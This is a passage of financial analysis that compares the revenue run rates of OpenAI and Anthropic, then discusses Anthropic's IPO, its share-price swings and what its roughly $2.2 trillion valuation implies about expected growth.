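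The Cursor figure would be a quarter of the company's annualised revenue, which is surprisingly high given that Cursor said only 5% of its traffic went to OpenAI's models. Programmers may have used those models for long, expensive jobs, or one of the two figures may be wrong. Either way, OpenAI could threaten to stop selling to Cursor without risking much of its own revenue.

OpenAI's consumer business has grown more slowly than Anthropic's sales to businesses. Brookhart and colleagues put the two companies' combined run rate at about $100 billion in July 2026, and Sacra estimated Anthropic's at $65 billion, which leaves around $35 billion for OpenAI. In June, Axios described reports that OpenAI was missing its internal revenue targets. OpenAI appears to have done better than Anthropic for part of the summer, but in December Fortune published *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*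 (2026).

Investors can't yet compare OpenAI and Anthropic by their stock market prices because OpenAI's shares are not listed. In the newsletter post *AI* (2026), Parekh expects them to be listed next year. Parekh used to work at Goldman Sachs, one of the banks leading Anthropic's offering. Private investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion when it raised $122 billion, and Anthropic at $965 billion in May. PitchBook (2026), which sells data to investors, scored the quality of Anthropic's business at 8.2 out of 10 and OpenAI's at 4.8. It concluded that the market had mispriced at least one of them.

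Anthropic went public at $83 a share. The shares rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Within a week they had fallen below $83, as Terrats reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). According to the same Fortune article on OpenAI's growth, they were about 45% above the offer price by December 4, which implies a company value of around $2.2 trillion.

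A $2.2 trillion valuation for Anthropic would be about 27 times the $80 billion run rate that Sacra estimated for October. Cordle put the usual range for mature, profitable software companies at 8 to 12 times revenue. To justify that valuation at 10 times revenue, Anthropic would need to take in $220 billion a year. That would take about eight months at the third quarter's growth rate, but more than two and a half years at 10% a quarter.

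Investors are clearly paying for growth, but we can't tell from the price where they expect it to come from. People betting on Claude Code, API sales or much more capable AI could all have bought at the same price. The shares also moved by more than 45% in under two weeks, and Anthropic's relations with its rivals can't have changed nearly that much in that time.
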